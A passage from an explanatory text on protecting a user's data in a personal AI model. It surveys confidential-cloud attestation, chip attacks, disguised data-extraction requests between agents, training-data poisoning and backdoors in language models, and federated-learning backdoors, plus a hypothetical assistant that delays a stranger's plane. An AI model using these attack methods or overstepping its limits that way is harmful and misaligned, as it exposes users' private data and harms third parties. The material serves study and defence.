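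Encryption wouldn't help if the virtual machine ran software that copied everything to the travel company. The hardware therefore provides attestation, a signed statement identifying the software it has loaded. Ruth's phone, or a service acting for it, can compare that statement with a list of approved software before sending anything.

### Apple's and Google's private clouds

When Ruth's request is too demanding for her iPhone, Apple's system handles it as follows.

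1. The phone asks for available servers. A relay run by another company hides its internet address, and the load balancer that picks the servers doesn't learn who she is.
2. The phone checks the servers' certificates and compares their attested software with a public log, from which Apple can't remove a release unnoticed.
3. It encrypts the request so that only those servers can read it.
4. A server computes the answer and deletes the request. The servers have no remote shell and no general-purpose logging, and they change their storage keys at every restart, which makes anything left on the disk unreadable.

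Apple publishes the software and part of its source code for outsiders to examine. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* also describes a simulated server for researchers and rewards for finding serious flaws. But Apple gives itself up to 90 days to publish a release after logging it. Ruth's phone could therefore accept a version that no outsider has examined yet, although the log would preserve evidence of what ran.

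Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024), a comment by a security firm, points out that a service can keep the promise to retain nothing when it answers requests, but not when it trains a model on them. The promise also means that the servers can't store Ruth's memory between sessions, so her user model has to stay somewhere else, such as her phone, which can send only the entries that a request needs.

Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes a similar service that uses AMD processors with TEEs and Google's own AI chips. It discards the user's data when her session ends, and outside companies run the relays that hide her address. The main difference is that Ruth's phone relies on Google to check the attestation. According to Anderson and colleagues, the phone trusts a public key built into its software, and Google's internal services let a server use the matching private key only after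 they have verified the server's attestation.

At the launch in November 2025, Google published hashes of the server programs. A hash can show that a program has changed but not what it does. Google planned to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence in later releases.

Google hired ten consultants from the firm NCC Group, who spent 100 working days on the audit. They concluded that user data could reach outsiders only if Google "as a whole organization" decided to expose them. They also found a timing leak in the relay that might identify users under particular conditions; Google replied that traffic from many users hides the pattern. The review excluded the AMD platform and the phone apps. On this evidence, the service strongly protects Ruth's data against a rogue employee but doesn't guarantee her privacy from Google itself. The auditors' reasoning about whoever builds the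 hardware also applies to Apple, which designs its own server chips and approves the software.

In 2026 Apple extended Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centres, with Intel and Nvidia chips. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes an append-only register of every machine in the service. For parts that could leak data if compromised, Apple requires attestation based on at least two independent suppliers. Google Cloud says the companies built open-source host software so that outsiders can inspect it. Apple planned to phase in the full protections during a summer preview.

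### Attacks on the chips

*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) broke the attestation behind such systems with equipment costing less than $1,000. The attack works because current server TEEs encrypt memory deterministically, so the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext.

The researchers placed a device called an interposer between a memory module and its socket, and altered the operating system so that the data they wanted passed through the device. While Intel's software signed an attestation, they matched the encrypted values it read against a dictionary of ciphertexts they had compiled, and used the matches to recover the signing key. They could then use the key to forge an attestation for software running without protection. They also presented an Nvidia attestation from a different computer as their own, and extracted keys from a protected virtual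 machine on a recent AMD processor.

*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, by an engineer at a company that builds on this hardware, puts the time needed for the attack at about 15 minutes. A related attack, WireTap, took under 45 minutes on older Intel systems. *TEE Anchor* (2026) traces a third attack, Battering RAM, to the same deterministic encryption, which only new hardware can fix.

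Intel and AMD replied that their TEEs aren't meant to prevent physical attacks of this kind. Intel says a microcode update can't fix the encryption, and AMD planned no firmware update.

The travel company would have trouble getting an interposer into a guarded data centre. The operator's staff could do it most easily, and the operator is one of the parties a TEE is supposed to keep out. Chuang and colleagues report no attack on Apple's or Google's private AI service. Apple's original design also accounts for the possibility that someone physically compromises a server. It hides users' identities from the load balancer so that an attacker can't steer Ruth's requests to that server.

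An attacker with a stolen signing key could also make a machine in another building pass as a protected server. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* notes that the ordinary Intel attestation on Google Cloud has no signature from Google showing that the machine is on Google's premises. Apple's register of machines appears to address this, though it wouldn't help if the key came from a registered machine.

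Guards don't stop attacks through software. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes an attack that extracted a root secret from AMD's EPYC Milan processors without touching the hardware. The researchers exploited a firmware weakness to run their own code on the chip's security processor, then read the secret from its fuses. A service that accepts attestations from those processors can no longer be sure the attestations are genuine.

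### Leaks through ordinary requests

Even perfectly secure hardware can't hide what the assistant sends out on purpose. If Ruth asks for a hotel near a kidney clinic, the search engine gets a strong hint about her health. A relay can hide her internet address but not the words of the query, and a booking site usually has her name as well. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research that found clicking, scrolling and navigating can also reveal facts about the user.

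An outsider can also design the choices so that the assistant's selection reveals a secret. Suppose the travel company's page has 1,024 links, numbered 0 to 1,023, and an instruction to open the one that matches the user's budget. If the assistant opens link 900, the company learns that her budget is €900, even though the assistant never wrote that in a message. Choosing one of 1,024 links can reveal log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits.

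In *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973), Butler Lampson described the general problem of letting someone else's program work on a customer's confidential data without the program passing the data to anyone else. The program might save the data or send it in a message. It might also encode the data in something it is allowed to produce, such as its bill. Or it might use a covert channel, which is one not intended for communication, such as how heavily the program loads the computer. Lampson proposed blocking such channels or letting the customer determine what went into them.

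Ruth's assistant has to send requests to be useful, so it can't block that channel completely. A rate limit makes it narrower. If the assistant sends r requests and picks each from n addresses, its choices reveal at most

r × log₂ n bits

Ten requests with 1,024 options each could carry 100 bits. A saved note of 500 characters, at eight bits per character, would take 400 such requests, so a limit on requests can stop the theft of a whole user model. It does little to protect small facts, such as the user's diet, which a single choice can reveal. The company can also collect more the next day, and the timing of requests can carry information that the formula doesn't count.

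Fixed requests offer stronger protection. The assistant downloads the same pages at the same times regardless of what the user model contains, then selects what it needs on the user's phone. This satisfies the privacy guarantee for timetables, weather forecasts and price lists. It doesn't work for open-ended searches, because nobody can list in advance every page the user might need, and making a booking still reveals the user's choice.

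Private information retrieval lets Ruth fetch one record from a database without revealing which one. In a version that Benny Chor and colleagues introduced in 1995, two servers hold identical copies of a database of, say, 1,024 hotels. Her phone picks a random set of record numbers and sends it to one server. It sends the other server the same set, but with the number of the hotel she wants added, or removed if it was already there. Each server combines the records in its set using XOR, an operation in which two identical records cancel out, and returns the result. When the phone combines the two results the same way, everything cancels except the record she wanted.

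Each server receives only a random set, so neither set reveals anything about Ruth's choice unless the two are combined. On average, each server has to process half the database to return one record. Other versions use encryption and need only one server, but they usually require more computation. Either way, the database's owner has to offer the service, and a travel company that wants to know what Ruth is looking for has little reason to. The technique also can't hide that she made a query or what she does with the answer.

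### When another agent asks

The travel company could have its own agent ask Ruth's assistant about her. *Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks* (Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, 2025) tested this with an assistant that plans a trip by talking to a travel company's agent. In some runs, the company's agent tried to extract private data, such as medical details, or to get the assistant to delete calendar entries.

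One defence uses three filters, called firewalls. The first cuts the user's data down to what the task needs before they reach the assistant. The second converts messages from the company the assistant is dealing with into a fixed format, and the third corrects the assistant's choices as it works. A language model wrote the rules for the first and third from records of simulated conversations. The defence reduced leakage of private data from 70% to under 2%, and attacks that altered the user's data from 45% to zero.

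Shim and colleagues devised three attacks that disguise the request for information. Applied to Ruth, they would look like this:

- The company's agent shares a trip-planning page and asks the assistant to fill in the blank section on the client's needs.
- It sends a list of guesses, such as limits of 700, 900 and 1,200 euros, and asks the assistant to delete the wrong ones. The entry that remains is the answer.
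- It asks by e-mail for the one-word reply "completed", while a separate shared page tells the assistant to write down the details.

The researchers tried these tasks on an assistant whose prompt told it to get the owner's consent whenever someone requested information. The model often didn't recognise the tasks as requests, so it didn't start the consent procedure.

FlowSeal is a defence that runs in the software around the model. Each private record carries a label naming its owner and the people allowed to receive it. The software tracks which records the assistant has read and intercepts every outgoing message or edit. If the recipient is unknown, a separate model compares the records with the proposed text, without seeing the conversation, and answers only "safe" or "blocked". The assistant can then ask the owner for permission.

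The first four rows of the table give the share of private items that leaked. The middle column covers only Abdelnabi and colleagues' filter on the conversation with outsiders.

| | Consent prompt | Outgoing filter only | FlowSeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonating the owner | 1.9% | 19.2% | 0.0% |
| Filling in a shared page | 52.2% | 62.2% | 0.5% |
| Correcting a list | 75.6% | 54.2% | 2.3% |
| Splitting the request between channels | 43.8% | 63.9% | 2.2% |
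| Harmless tasks completed | 44.7% | 25.1% | 72.4% |
| Items shared when the owner was willing | 66.6% | 85.6% | 32.7% |

Shim and colleagues tested the filter after switching off the part that removes private data beforehand, so the assistant held everything the attacker wanted. The filter's poor results therefore don't contradict those of Abdelnabi and colleagues. The contrast suggests that withholding a fact from the assistant is safer than relying on a filter to stop the assistant from disclosing it.

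FlowSeal's result depends on both the code and the checking model. Without the interceptor, 28.4% of items leaked through the shared page. With the interceptor and a checker that approved everything, 24.9% leaked. The code ensures that the check happens, but a language model still makes the difficult judgement. Shim and colleagues' proof of confidentiality therefore holds except when the checker errs. They also exclude prompt injection from their threat model and acknowledge that an attacker might split one fact among several messages that each look harmless.

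In a small test with real Gmail and Notion accounts, correcting a list leaked 34.7% of items under an earlier defence that only advised the assistant, but none under FlowSeal.

The last row of the table shows FlowSeal's main drawback. Even when the owner was ready to agree, it shared the requested items only about a third of the time. Shim and colleagues attribute this to the assistant asking for consent less often. That can't be the whole explanation, because the assistant still asked 0.71 times per run, compared with about once under the other defences. If Ruth wanted the restaurant to know her diet, she might often have to tell it herself.

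Bargaining would reveal information about Ruth's budget even if the assistant never mentioned it. Suppose the company's agent asks whether 512 euros would be acceptable, then 768, then 896, halving the remaining range each time. Ten truthful yes-or-no answers would identify her limit among 1,024 possible values. A checker that looks for the number 900 would find nothing to block. Software could limit each seller to one or two offers, or have the assistant collect written offers from several companies and reply only to the one she chooses.

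## Accepting model updates and shared training

The defences described so far control what the assistant stores about Ruth, what it fetches and what it sends out, but they don't protect its weights. Before Ruth first used the assistant, its model was trained on text written mostly by strangers, and each new version may be trained on more. If the travel company's pages are in the training data, they can affect the assistant's answers even when it is offline and its memory contains nothing from the company.

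In principle, a provider could check for this with the noninterference equation by retraining the model without the company's pages and comparing the results, but training a large model costs far too much to repeat for every website.

### A nearly constant number of documents

Poisoned training data can give a model a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training text, which would be an enormous amount for a large model. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a joint study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this assumption.

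The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights). Half were trained on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so the largest of these received over 20 times as much text as the smallest. The rest, all in the two smaller sizes, received half or twice as many tokens per parameter. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each model's training text. Each document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens, to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger.

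The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents and at none with 100. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their percentage in fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly weakened the attack.

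Producing gibberish is a narrow behaviour and easy to notice. It could still be a nuisance. Anthropic suggests that someone might put the trigger on certain websites to make models useless for reading them. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether the backdoor survives the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a related experiment, continued training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cautions that the gibberish result doesn't prove that 250 documents could teach a leading model a complex rule for stealing data.

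### Getting a recommendation into the weights

An attacker also has to get the documents into the training data. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the chance for text posted as a public comment. They found comments on 3.4% of web pages in a large public crawl. In simulations, 71.9% of planted comments survived the extraction of plain text, and 5.5% of those survived the filters developers use to remove poor material:

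0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

An attacker who wanted 250 poisoned pages in the training data would therefore have to try about 190,000 pages, which automated software could do. This estimate assumes the attacker could post on every page with comments, so moderation would raise the number of pages to try. Advertisements didn't work for this attack because the crawler didn't save their text.

Graf and colleagues also planted a preference for one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus, which is close to what the travel company wants. The models' preferences shifted, but ordinary fine-tuning removed much of the effect. A model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of it, and one with 709 million kept less than 15%.

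Backdoors can survive later clean training. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted a rule that makes an agent download and run an attacker's program when it encounters a trigger. They then gave the models the kind of clean training that produces a working agent. When the trigger was ordinary text that the user's request already contained, at least one of 32 attempts succeeded for 13% of prompts with the smallest model (0.6 billion parameters) and 93% with the largest (4 billion). When the trigger was a rare string that the attacker had to insert, the figures were 2% and 10.5%. Clean training may remove a general preference more easily than a rule whose trigger never appears in the clean examples.

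These results required poison in 0.1% of the training text, or about 100 million tokens. With about 500,000 tokens, close to the amount in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents, the rare trigger worked for only 1.4% of prompts in a single run. So roughly the amount of poison that was enough to cause gibberish rarely produced this more dangerous behaviour, at least in a 4-billion-parameter model.

Filters are poor at telling poisoned text from clean text. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) compared text from three published attacks with clean counterparts, and the shares that survived filtering differed by at most 6.4 percentage points. A standard quality classifier kept 42.6% of the text from Poison Fountain, a campaign to feed AI developers bad data, but only 11.2% of ordinary English pages. Like the screens on Ruth's memory, such filters assess how text reads and can't determine whether it is true.

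In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) got poisoned training data past even a filter designed with knowledge of the attack. They instructed a model to love the United Kingdom and had it write short answers to everyday questions, then deleted every answer that visibly showed that sentiment. Models fine-tuned on the remaining answers still came to favour the United Kingdom. The attack survived 11 defences, including one in which another model paraphrased every answer. Unlike Souly and colleagues' backdoors, it depended on the percentage of poisoned examples, with 2,000 in 5,000 working about as well as 4,000 in 10,000. Adding clean data can therefore weaken some poisoning attacks, but a developer can't rely on it to weaken all of them.

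### What a valid signature proves

A model update is a set of files, and a digital signature can show that nobody has altered them since the publisher signed. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard format in which the publisher's software computes a hash of each file and signs the complete list. According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company has signed all the models it publishes in its own catalogue since March 2025.

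A signature protects only the files it covers, and only if someone checks it. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) warns that publishers often sign the weights but not the templates that software wraps around each prompt, so an attacker can change them. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) reports that checking signatures when a model goes into service is still a manual step.

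Suppose the provider collects web pages in May, including 250 from the travel company that are designed to plant a backdoor. The provider unknowingly trains a model on them and signs it in August. The signature is valid because nobody has changed the model's files since. Google (2025) says that signing lets users trust a model on the assumption that the training infrastructure is trustworthy. The infrastructure is trustworthy in this example, but the model is still poisoned.

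A dataset record covers the earlier stage. *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026) describes one in which software hashes every training sample, then combines the hashes in a tree until one remains, so changing any sample changes the final hash. *Trustworthy AI LLM Scalability Risk Index (LSRI)* (2026) recommends publishing such hashes in a permanent log before training starts, so that nobody can rewrite the record later. The record would list the travel company's 250 pages like any others, but once someone exposes those pages, the provider can look up which versions of the model learned from them.

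The record must also describe the data actually used to train the model. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) notes that developers lack an efficient way to link records of training data to the model cryptographically. Without that link, a dishonest provider could publish a record of one dataset and train on another.

Reproducible builds let outsiders repeat a production step and check that they get exactly the same file. More than 96% of the packages in one release of Debian, a free operating system, pass this test. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, applied the idea to quantised models, which have their numbers rounded to fit on ordinary computers. Someone other than the original developer often does the rounding, so the developer's signature doesn't cover the result.

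None of 198 popular repositories recorded enough about the software and settings they used for an exact rebuild. Better records could solve much of this problem. When Liu and Tsai supplied two missing details for four repositories, they reproduced seven of eight files exactly. One compiler setting also gave identical results on all the machines they tested, with almost no loss of quality. But a rebuild confirms only that the rounded model came from the original weights, and it reproduces any backdoor those weights contain.

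### Averaging changes from 1,000 phones

Ruth's own chats can become training data too. Federated learning lets a developer train on many people's data without collecting it. As *BackFed* (2025) describes the process, a server sends the current model to a random selection of devices, and each trains the model on its own data. The devices return only the changes to the weights, and the server averages these to produce the next version. With 1,000 devices, a plain average gives

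new weights = old weights + (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ₁₀₀₀) / 1,000

where each Δ is one device's change.

Suppose one weight is 0.20, an attacker wants it to be 0.70, and the changes from the other 999 phones add up to zero. The attacker needs an average change of 0.50, so their phone multiplies that by 1,000 and sends 500. Averaging all 1,000 changes then raises the weight to 0.70 for everyone. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018) gives the general rule and tests it on word prediction, where multiplying by 100 was enough to make the planted behaviour succeed every time.

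The standard remedy is to limit the size of each device's update, measured as the length of its whole list of changes. To take a single weight as an example, if the limit is 0.50, the server cuts the attacker's change from 500 to 0.50, which moves the weight by 0.0005 after averaging. *Thinking Two Moves Ahead* (2022) explains that such a limit stops any one user from dominating the average.

*Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (2019) reported that limiting the size of model updates considerably weakened the attacks known at the time. But in *Attack of the Tails* (2020), carefully tuned updates within the limit got past every defence the paper considered. *Non-Cooperative Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2024) tested eight attackers over several rounds and found that a limit made little difference to their success. Adding random noise to the training weakened the attacks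 but made the model noticeably less accurate.

Persistence helps because small changes add up over many rounds. Eight devices that each send the maximum change move the weight by 0.004 a round, so they need 125 rounds to add the full 0.50, provided that honest devices don't push it back.

### Hiding a contribution while checking it

Changes to weights can reveal something about the data used to compute them, so Ruth may not want the server to see hers. In secure aggregation, each pair of phones agrees on a secret number, which one phone adds to its change and the other subtracts, so that it cancels out in the total. Suppose Ruth's change is 2, another user's is 3, and their shared secret is 10. Her phone sends 12 and the other sends −7. The server adds them and gets 5, the correct sum, without learning either change.

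The same masking hides an oversized change from an attacker, such as 500. *Keyed Provenance Watermarking with Complementary Lattice-Based Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2026) states that secure aggregation protects confidentiality but can't stop a device from sending a malicious change. The server can't reduce a change it can't see, and it can't rely on the attacker's phone to do so.

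A zero-knowledge proof can partly resolve this. The phone proves that its change is within the limit without revealing the change, but this takes extra computation. *Armadillo* (2025) presents a form of secure aggregation that keeps working when a limited share of devices try to disrupt it. Developers can combine it with such checks.

*End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026) describes how a server can prove to outsiders that it filtered devices' changes correctly. The server compares the directions of the changes and leaves out those that disagree too much with the rest. The proofs don't reveal any device's change or how many the server rejected, which also makes it harder for attackers to learn where the threshold lies. Hiding Ruth's change from the server itself is a separate protection.

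A proof that a model update is small or points in the usual direction doesn't show that it was made honestly, and attackers can design updates that pass these checks. A direction check may also reject updates from honest users with unusual habits.

Poisoned contributions can also threaten other people's privacy. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes an attack in which poisoned examples, submitted to a shared training set, make the model reveal private data from that set. In a test with 100 poisoned examples among 5,040 harmless ones, most filters caught none, and the best missed more than half. If Ruth opts out of shared training, she keeps her own data out of such a model, but she is still exposed to other people's poisoned examples if she keeps using it.

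### Saving facts as text or training them in

A provider could also fine-tune a personal model for Ruth, often by training a small set of extra weights to add to the general model. The assistant could then pick up her tone and habits without retrieving notes for every request. Facts about her, though, are easier to protect in saved text than in weights.

| | Facts saved as text | Facts trained into a personal model |
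|---|---|---|
| Privacy | Software can give the model only the entries a request needs | Every request uses weights that may reveal any of the facts |
| Inspection | Ruth can read each entry and its origin label | She can only question the model and judge from its answers |
| Removal | She deletes the entry and its copies | The provider retrains the personal weights without the fact, and needs the remaining training text to do so |
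| New general model | The entries carry over | The personal weights usually need retraining |

Training also breaks the link between a fact and its source. Each example alters many weights, and each weight reflects many examples, so no label can show that "Ruth's regular agency" came from the company's e-mail. If the personal model supplies an account number for a payment, the software has no record of whether Ruth or a thief provided it and has to treat it as untrusted.

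It is hard to predict how much damage one false e-mail would do to a personal model. Years of genuine messages would dilute false ones if Draganov and colleagues' result applies, but wouldn't dilute enough false ones to protect the model if Souly and colleagues' result applies and the false messages are numerous enough. Neither experiment planted a false fact about one person. A cautious designer would keep facts as labelled text and train personal weights, if at all, only on examples Ruth has approved, such as letters she wrote herself.

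### Freezing, delaying or testing an update

If the assistant's model runs on Ruth's own device, she could refuse new versions. This would keep out any new poisoning but leave in place any that the current version contains. The model's general knowledge would also go out of date, although web searches can make up for some of that.

The bigger drawback of freezing a model is missing security fixes. Developers train newer models to resist prompt injection, and a frozen model doesn't get that training. The gain from each version may be small, since GPT-5.5 saved almost as many of Pulipaka and colleagues' planted memories as GPT-5.4 did. Fixes to the surrounding software often matter more. They can repair a faulty permission check, a leak in the memory store or a mistake in how the software tracks labels, and a designer can install them without changing the weights.

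Delaying an update helps only if someone examines it in the meantime. With Apple's private cloud, for example, a phone that waited until Apple had published a release would at least give outsiders a chance to look first. But attackers can use a published fix to find the flaw it corrects, so each day of delay leaves Ruth exposed to attack.

Testers can ask the old and new models the same questions and compare their answers. If Ruth's assistant suddenly recommends one travel company in half its answers about holidays, the comparison will show it. A backdoor is much harder to find, because the tester doesn't know the trigger. Hu and colleagues' poisoned models scored as well as clean ones on ordinary tests. At the largest size, after the first stage of training, the poisoned models averaged 58.5% and the clean ones 58.3%. Draganov and colleagues had some success with audits that question a finished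 model about its preferences, but less when a password triggered the behaviour.

Hu and colleagues therefore recommend checking an agent's actions before they run, by limiting its permissions and having a person confirm risky steps. These checks apply whether a web page or the model's weights prompted the action. Separating the planner from the reader isn't enough here, because a poisoned planner can write a harmful plan in response to Ruth's own words, without seeing any outside text. The payment rule that accepts only accounts she has entered would still block a transfer to a thief.

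A reasonable policy is to install fixes to the surrounding software promptly, hold new weights back for testing, and keep the old weights in case the new ones cause problems. That requires the provider to release fixes and weights separately. If they come in one package, Ruth can't delay the weights without also delaying the fixes.

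## Holding the provider to the guarantee

The company that ships Ruth's updates also runs most of the other safeguards. It wrote the memory software, the payment rules and the screen where she approves entries, and it can change any of them overnight. It can also sell advertisers access to her, and a court can order it to hand over her chats. Privacy International's *Are AI Assistants built for us or to exploit us?* warns that a company can start using people's data differently with one update or policy change. The group wants assurances written into code as well as policy, and audits of how companies process data.

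Lang conceded that outsiders would struggle to verify how a company had built his adviser. Most of what providers promise is also hard for outsiders to verify. Attestation lets Ruth's phone check which software a server is running, but only if the provider offers it.

### Advertising in ChatGPT

OpenAI began testing adverts in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026. Labelled adverts appear below answers on the Free and Go plans, but not on other plans. Free users can turn them off if they accept lower usage limits.

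*OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) describes a language model, called the orchestrator, that works out what the user wants over several messages. According to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Isn't Planning Prompt-Level Reports For ChatGPT Ads*, the orchestrator then writes search queries for adverts. If someone asks about a trip to Yosemite and later about a shoe brand, it may search for shoes suited to a hiking trip, though the user never connected the two. Software filters and scores the matching adverts, then holds an auction among the best.

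OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* says that ChatGPT may use its memories of Ruth and her recent chats to choose the advert if both memory and ad personalisation are on. Pogorelec (2026), in *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about*, reported that past chats and memories played no part, but OpenAI's account is more recent. Reports also differ on whether personalisation is on by default. AdExchanger's *How OpenAI Decides Which ChatGPT Ads To Show You* refers to users who have opted into personalised adverts, while Digiday's *OpenAI would like to remind marketers* describes personalisation that applies unless users switch it off. OpenAI isn't initially offering personalised adverts in the European Economic Area or Switzerland.

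Elsewhere, a separate setting keeps past chats and memory out of ad selection. Some of the user model may still reach ad selection, because personalised adverts can also draw on the current chat, including answers that ChatGPT has personalised. If an answer mentions that Ruth is vegetarian, that fact becomes part of the current chat.

### What advertisers learn

OpenAI gives advertisers totals, such as views, clicks and spending, but no chats, memories or names. For some AI searches, Google's reports to advertisers also include a search term that approximates what the user wanted.

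Advertisers can still target people they already know. The travel company has Ruth's e-mail address from the Lisbon weekend. OpenAI's *Set up Custom Audiences for your Campaign* explains that a company can upload its customers' e-mail addresses or phone numbers, which OpenAI matches to ChatGPT users. The company can then bid up to ten times its usual maximum when one of those customers is chatting. A list needs at least 25,000 matched users, and the company can't see who matched. For *How ChatGPT Targets Ads To You Based On Your Prompts*, Cox (2026) tested the system by buying two adverts and found that advertisers can also upload Android phones' advertising identifiers.

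Ruth reveals more if she clicks. Search Engine Journal notes that tags in an advert's web address remain after a click, so the company can give each campaign its own tag. If Ruth clicks an advert from a campaign with the hint "people planning a train holiday on a budget" and books in her own name, the company can connect her with that campaign. OpenAI matches hints only loosely, so the company learns that she probably fits the description. This still violates the privacy guarantee, because what the company observes depends on something she told only the assistant. OpenAI's *Ad Tools Terms* forbid advertisers from using its audience tools or the related reports to identify users, but OpenAI can act on a breach only after someone discovers it.

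OpenAI also receives information from advertisers, who can install its code on their websites to measure an advert's effect. Buchodi (2026) reports in *ChatGPT now knows what you do on other websites via ad collector* that this code sends OpenAI data about the page being viewed, along with a cookie that ChatGPT has tied to the visitor's account. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI's new ad tracker may know what you do after you leave*, some of these pages were about a medical condition and debt services, and the researcher couldn't verify one major part of the system. The findings suggest that OpenAI could link Ruth's browsing to her account, but they don't show what it does with the data.

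Chatbot websites can leak information without showing adverts. *6 of 9 AI chatbots pass chat titles or links to trackers* (Rijo, 2026) describes a study by the Spanish research institute IMDEA. A chat title such as "Train holidays under €900" would reveal Ruth's spending limit. Rejecting cookies left 80.8% of third-party services active, although an active service doesn't necessarily receive chat titles.

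Anthropic announced in February 2026 that Claude would stay free of adverts. Meta began using conversations with its assistant to choose adverts on Facebook and Instagram in December 2025, though not at first in the EU, Britain or South Korea.

### Checking that adverts don't change answers

OpenAI states that adverts run on separate systems from the chat model and that advertisers can't alter its answers. The conversation still affects the adverts. In effect, OpenAI promises strict noninterference between payments and answers, which is reasonable here because Ruth loses nothing useful if payments can't affect the answers she gets.

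| OpenAI's promise | What an outsider can check | What remains hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Adverts don't influence answers | Whether answers differ between accounts with and without adverts | How OpenAI trained the model, and small or narrowly aimed effects |
| Advertisers receive only totals | The reports, by buying an advert | Whether OpenAI gives any advertiser more |
| Memory doesn't affect adverts when its setting is off | Whether accounts with different memories see different adverts | Which data the ad system reads |
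| OpenAI deletes uploaded customer lists, usually within 24 hours | Nothing | Copies on its servers |

Checking answers from outside takes a lot of data. Suppose an assistant recommends the travel company in 10% of answers about holidays, and an auditor wants to detect a rise to 12% on accounts with adverts. With a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, the number of answers needed from each group is about

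(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.12 × 0.88) / 0.02² ≈ 3,800

Even then, the auditor would probably miss a bias that affected only a few users, such as people who had once been to Lisbon. An auditor with access to the code and training records could look for the cause directly.

An advert can still reach ChatGPT's memory if Ruth brings it into the conversation. OpenAI says that clicking or hiding an advert adds nothing to memory. But if she chooses "Ask ChatGPT" to discuss an advert, ChatGPT may refer to that conversation in later chats if its chat-history setting is on. The advertiser's text would then need an origin label like any other outside material. OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced a test of Sponsored Agents, which users can talk to after clicking an advert. The advertiser sees the messages she sends directly to it, so she could reveal her spending limit while asking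 about a tour.

OpenAI's *Ad policies* (2026) bar misleading adverts and keep adverts out of conversations about topics such as personal health and serious financial hardship. Travel is among the permitted categories, and OpenAI expects to allow more over time. It reviews adverts mostly with its own automated systems.

The Canadian technology-law clinic CIPPIC argues that advertising gives the developer a second customer, whose needs it then starts to serve instead of the user's. This identifies a motive but doesn't show that OpenAI has changed any answers. Digiday reports that OpenAI has a target of $2.5 billion in advertising revenue and suggests judging the company by what it does when the target gets harder to reach.

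### AI loyalty

In *AI loyalty*, Aguirre, Dempsey and colleagues (2020) propose a stricter standard than labelling adverts. They call an AI system loyal to the degree that its design minimises conflicts of interest, makes the remaining ones obvious, and puts the user's interests first. They compare this to the fiduciary duty of doctors and lawyers, which is a legal obligation to act in their clients' interest.

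Under their criteria, users or auditors could see what goals the system pursues and, preferably, adjust the balance between factors such as price and privacy. The system would explain its decisions and track where data came from. Their main economic proposal is that the provider should earn money from people using the assistant, not from what it does for them. A subscription or including the assistant in the price of a phone would meet that condition, but a commission on package tours would not.

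Aguirre and colleagues argue that it isn't enough for providers to disclose their conflicts of interest, because disclosures end up in terms nobody reads or in notices so common that people dismiss them. ChatGPT's labelled adverts are easier to notice, but a label would help Ruth less if the payment had changed the answer itself, because she couldn't tell what the assistant would otherwise have recommended.

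The computer scientist Stuart Russell raised a different problem, which is that a loyal assistant might harm other people. In his example, a user has promised to have dinner with both his wife and a visiting secretary-general, and the assistant resolves the conflict by delaying the visitor's plane. Aguirre and colleagues answer that a loyal assistant would adopt its user's regard for others, subject to a required minimum. They concede that this does nothing about users with bad intentions.

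They also acknowledge that "best interest" is hard to define in law, that people often choose a free product over a private one, and that loyal assistants might go mainly to those who can pay. ChatGPT's plans already partly follow that pattern, since users can avoid adverts only by paying or by accepting less usage.

Their argument is weaker where they claim that an AI could be more loyal than a human professional because it has no salary or pride to protect. The company that makes the AI decides how it behaves and has a financial interest in those decisions. Loyalty therefore has to bind the company, as Queloz's worry about the adviser's maker also implies.

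### When a court wants the chats

*The New York Times* sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in December 2023. In May 2025, Ona Wang, a federal magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including those that users had asked it to delete. The newspapers suing OpenAI wanted evidence of ChatGPT reproducing their articles.

OpenAI normally removed deleted and temporary chats within 30 days. The order overrode that promise for users of the Free, Plus and Pro plans, among others. It didn't cover the Enterprise and Edu products, or business customers whose contracts meant OpenAI stored nothing. The duty to keep new chats ended on 26 September 2025, but OpenAI had to keep the logs it had already set aside.

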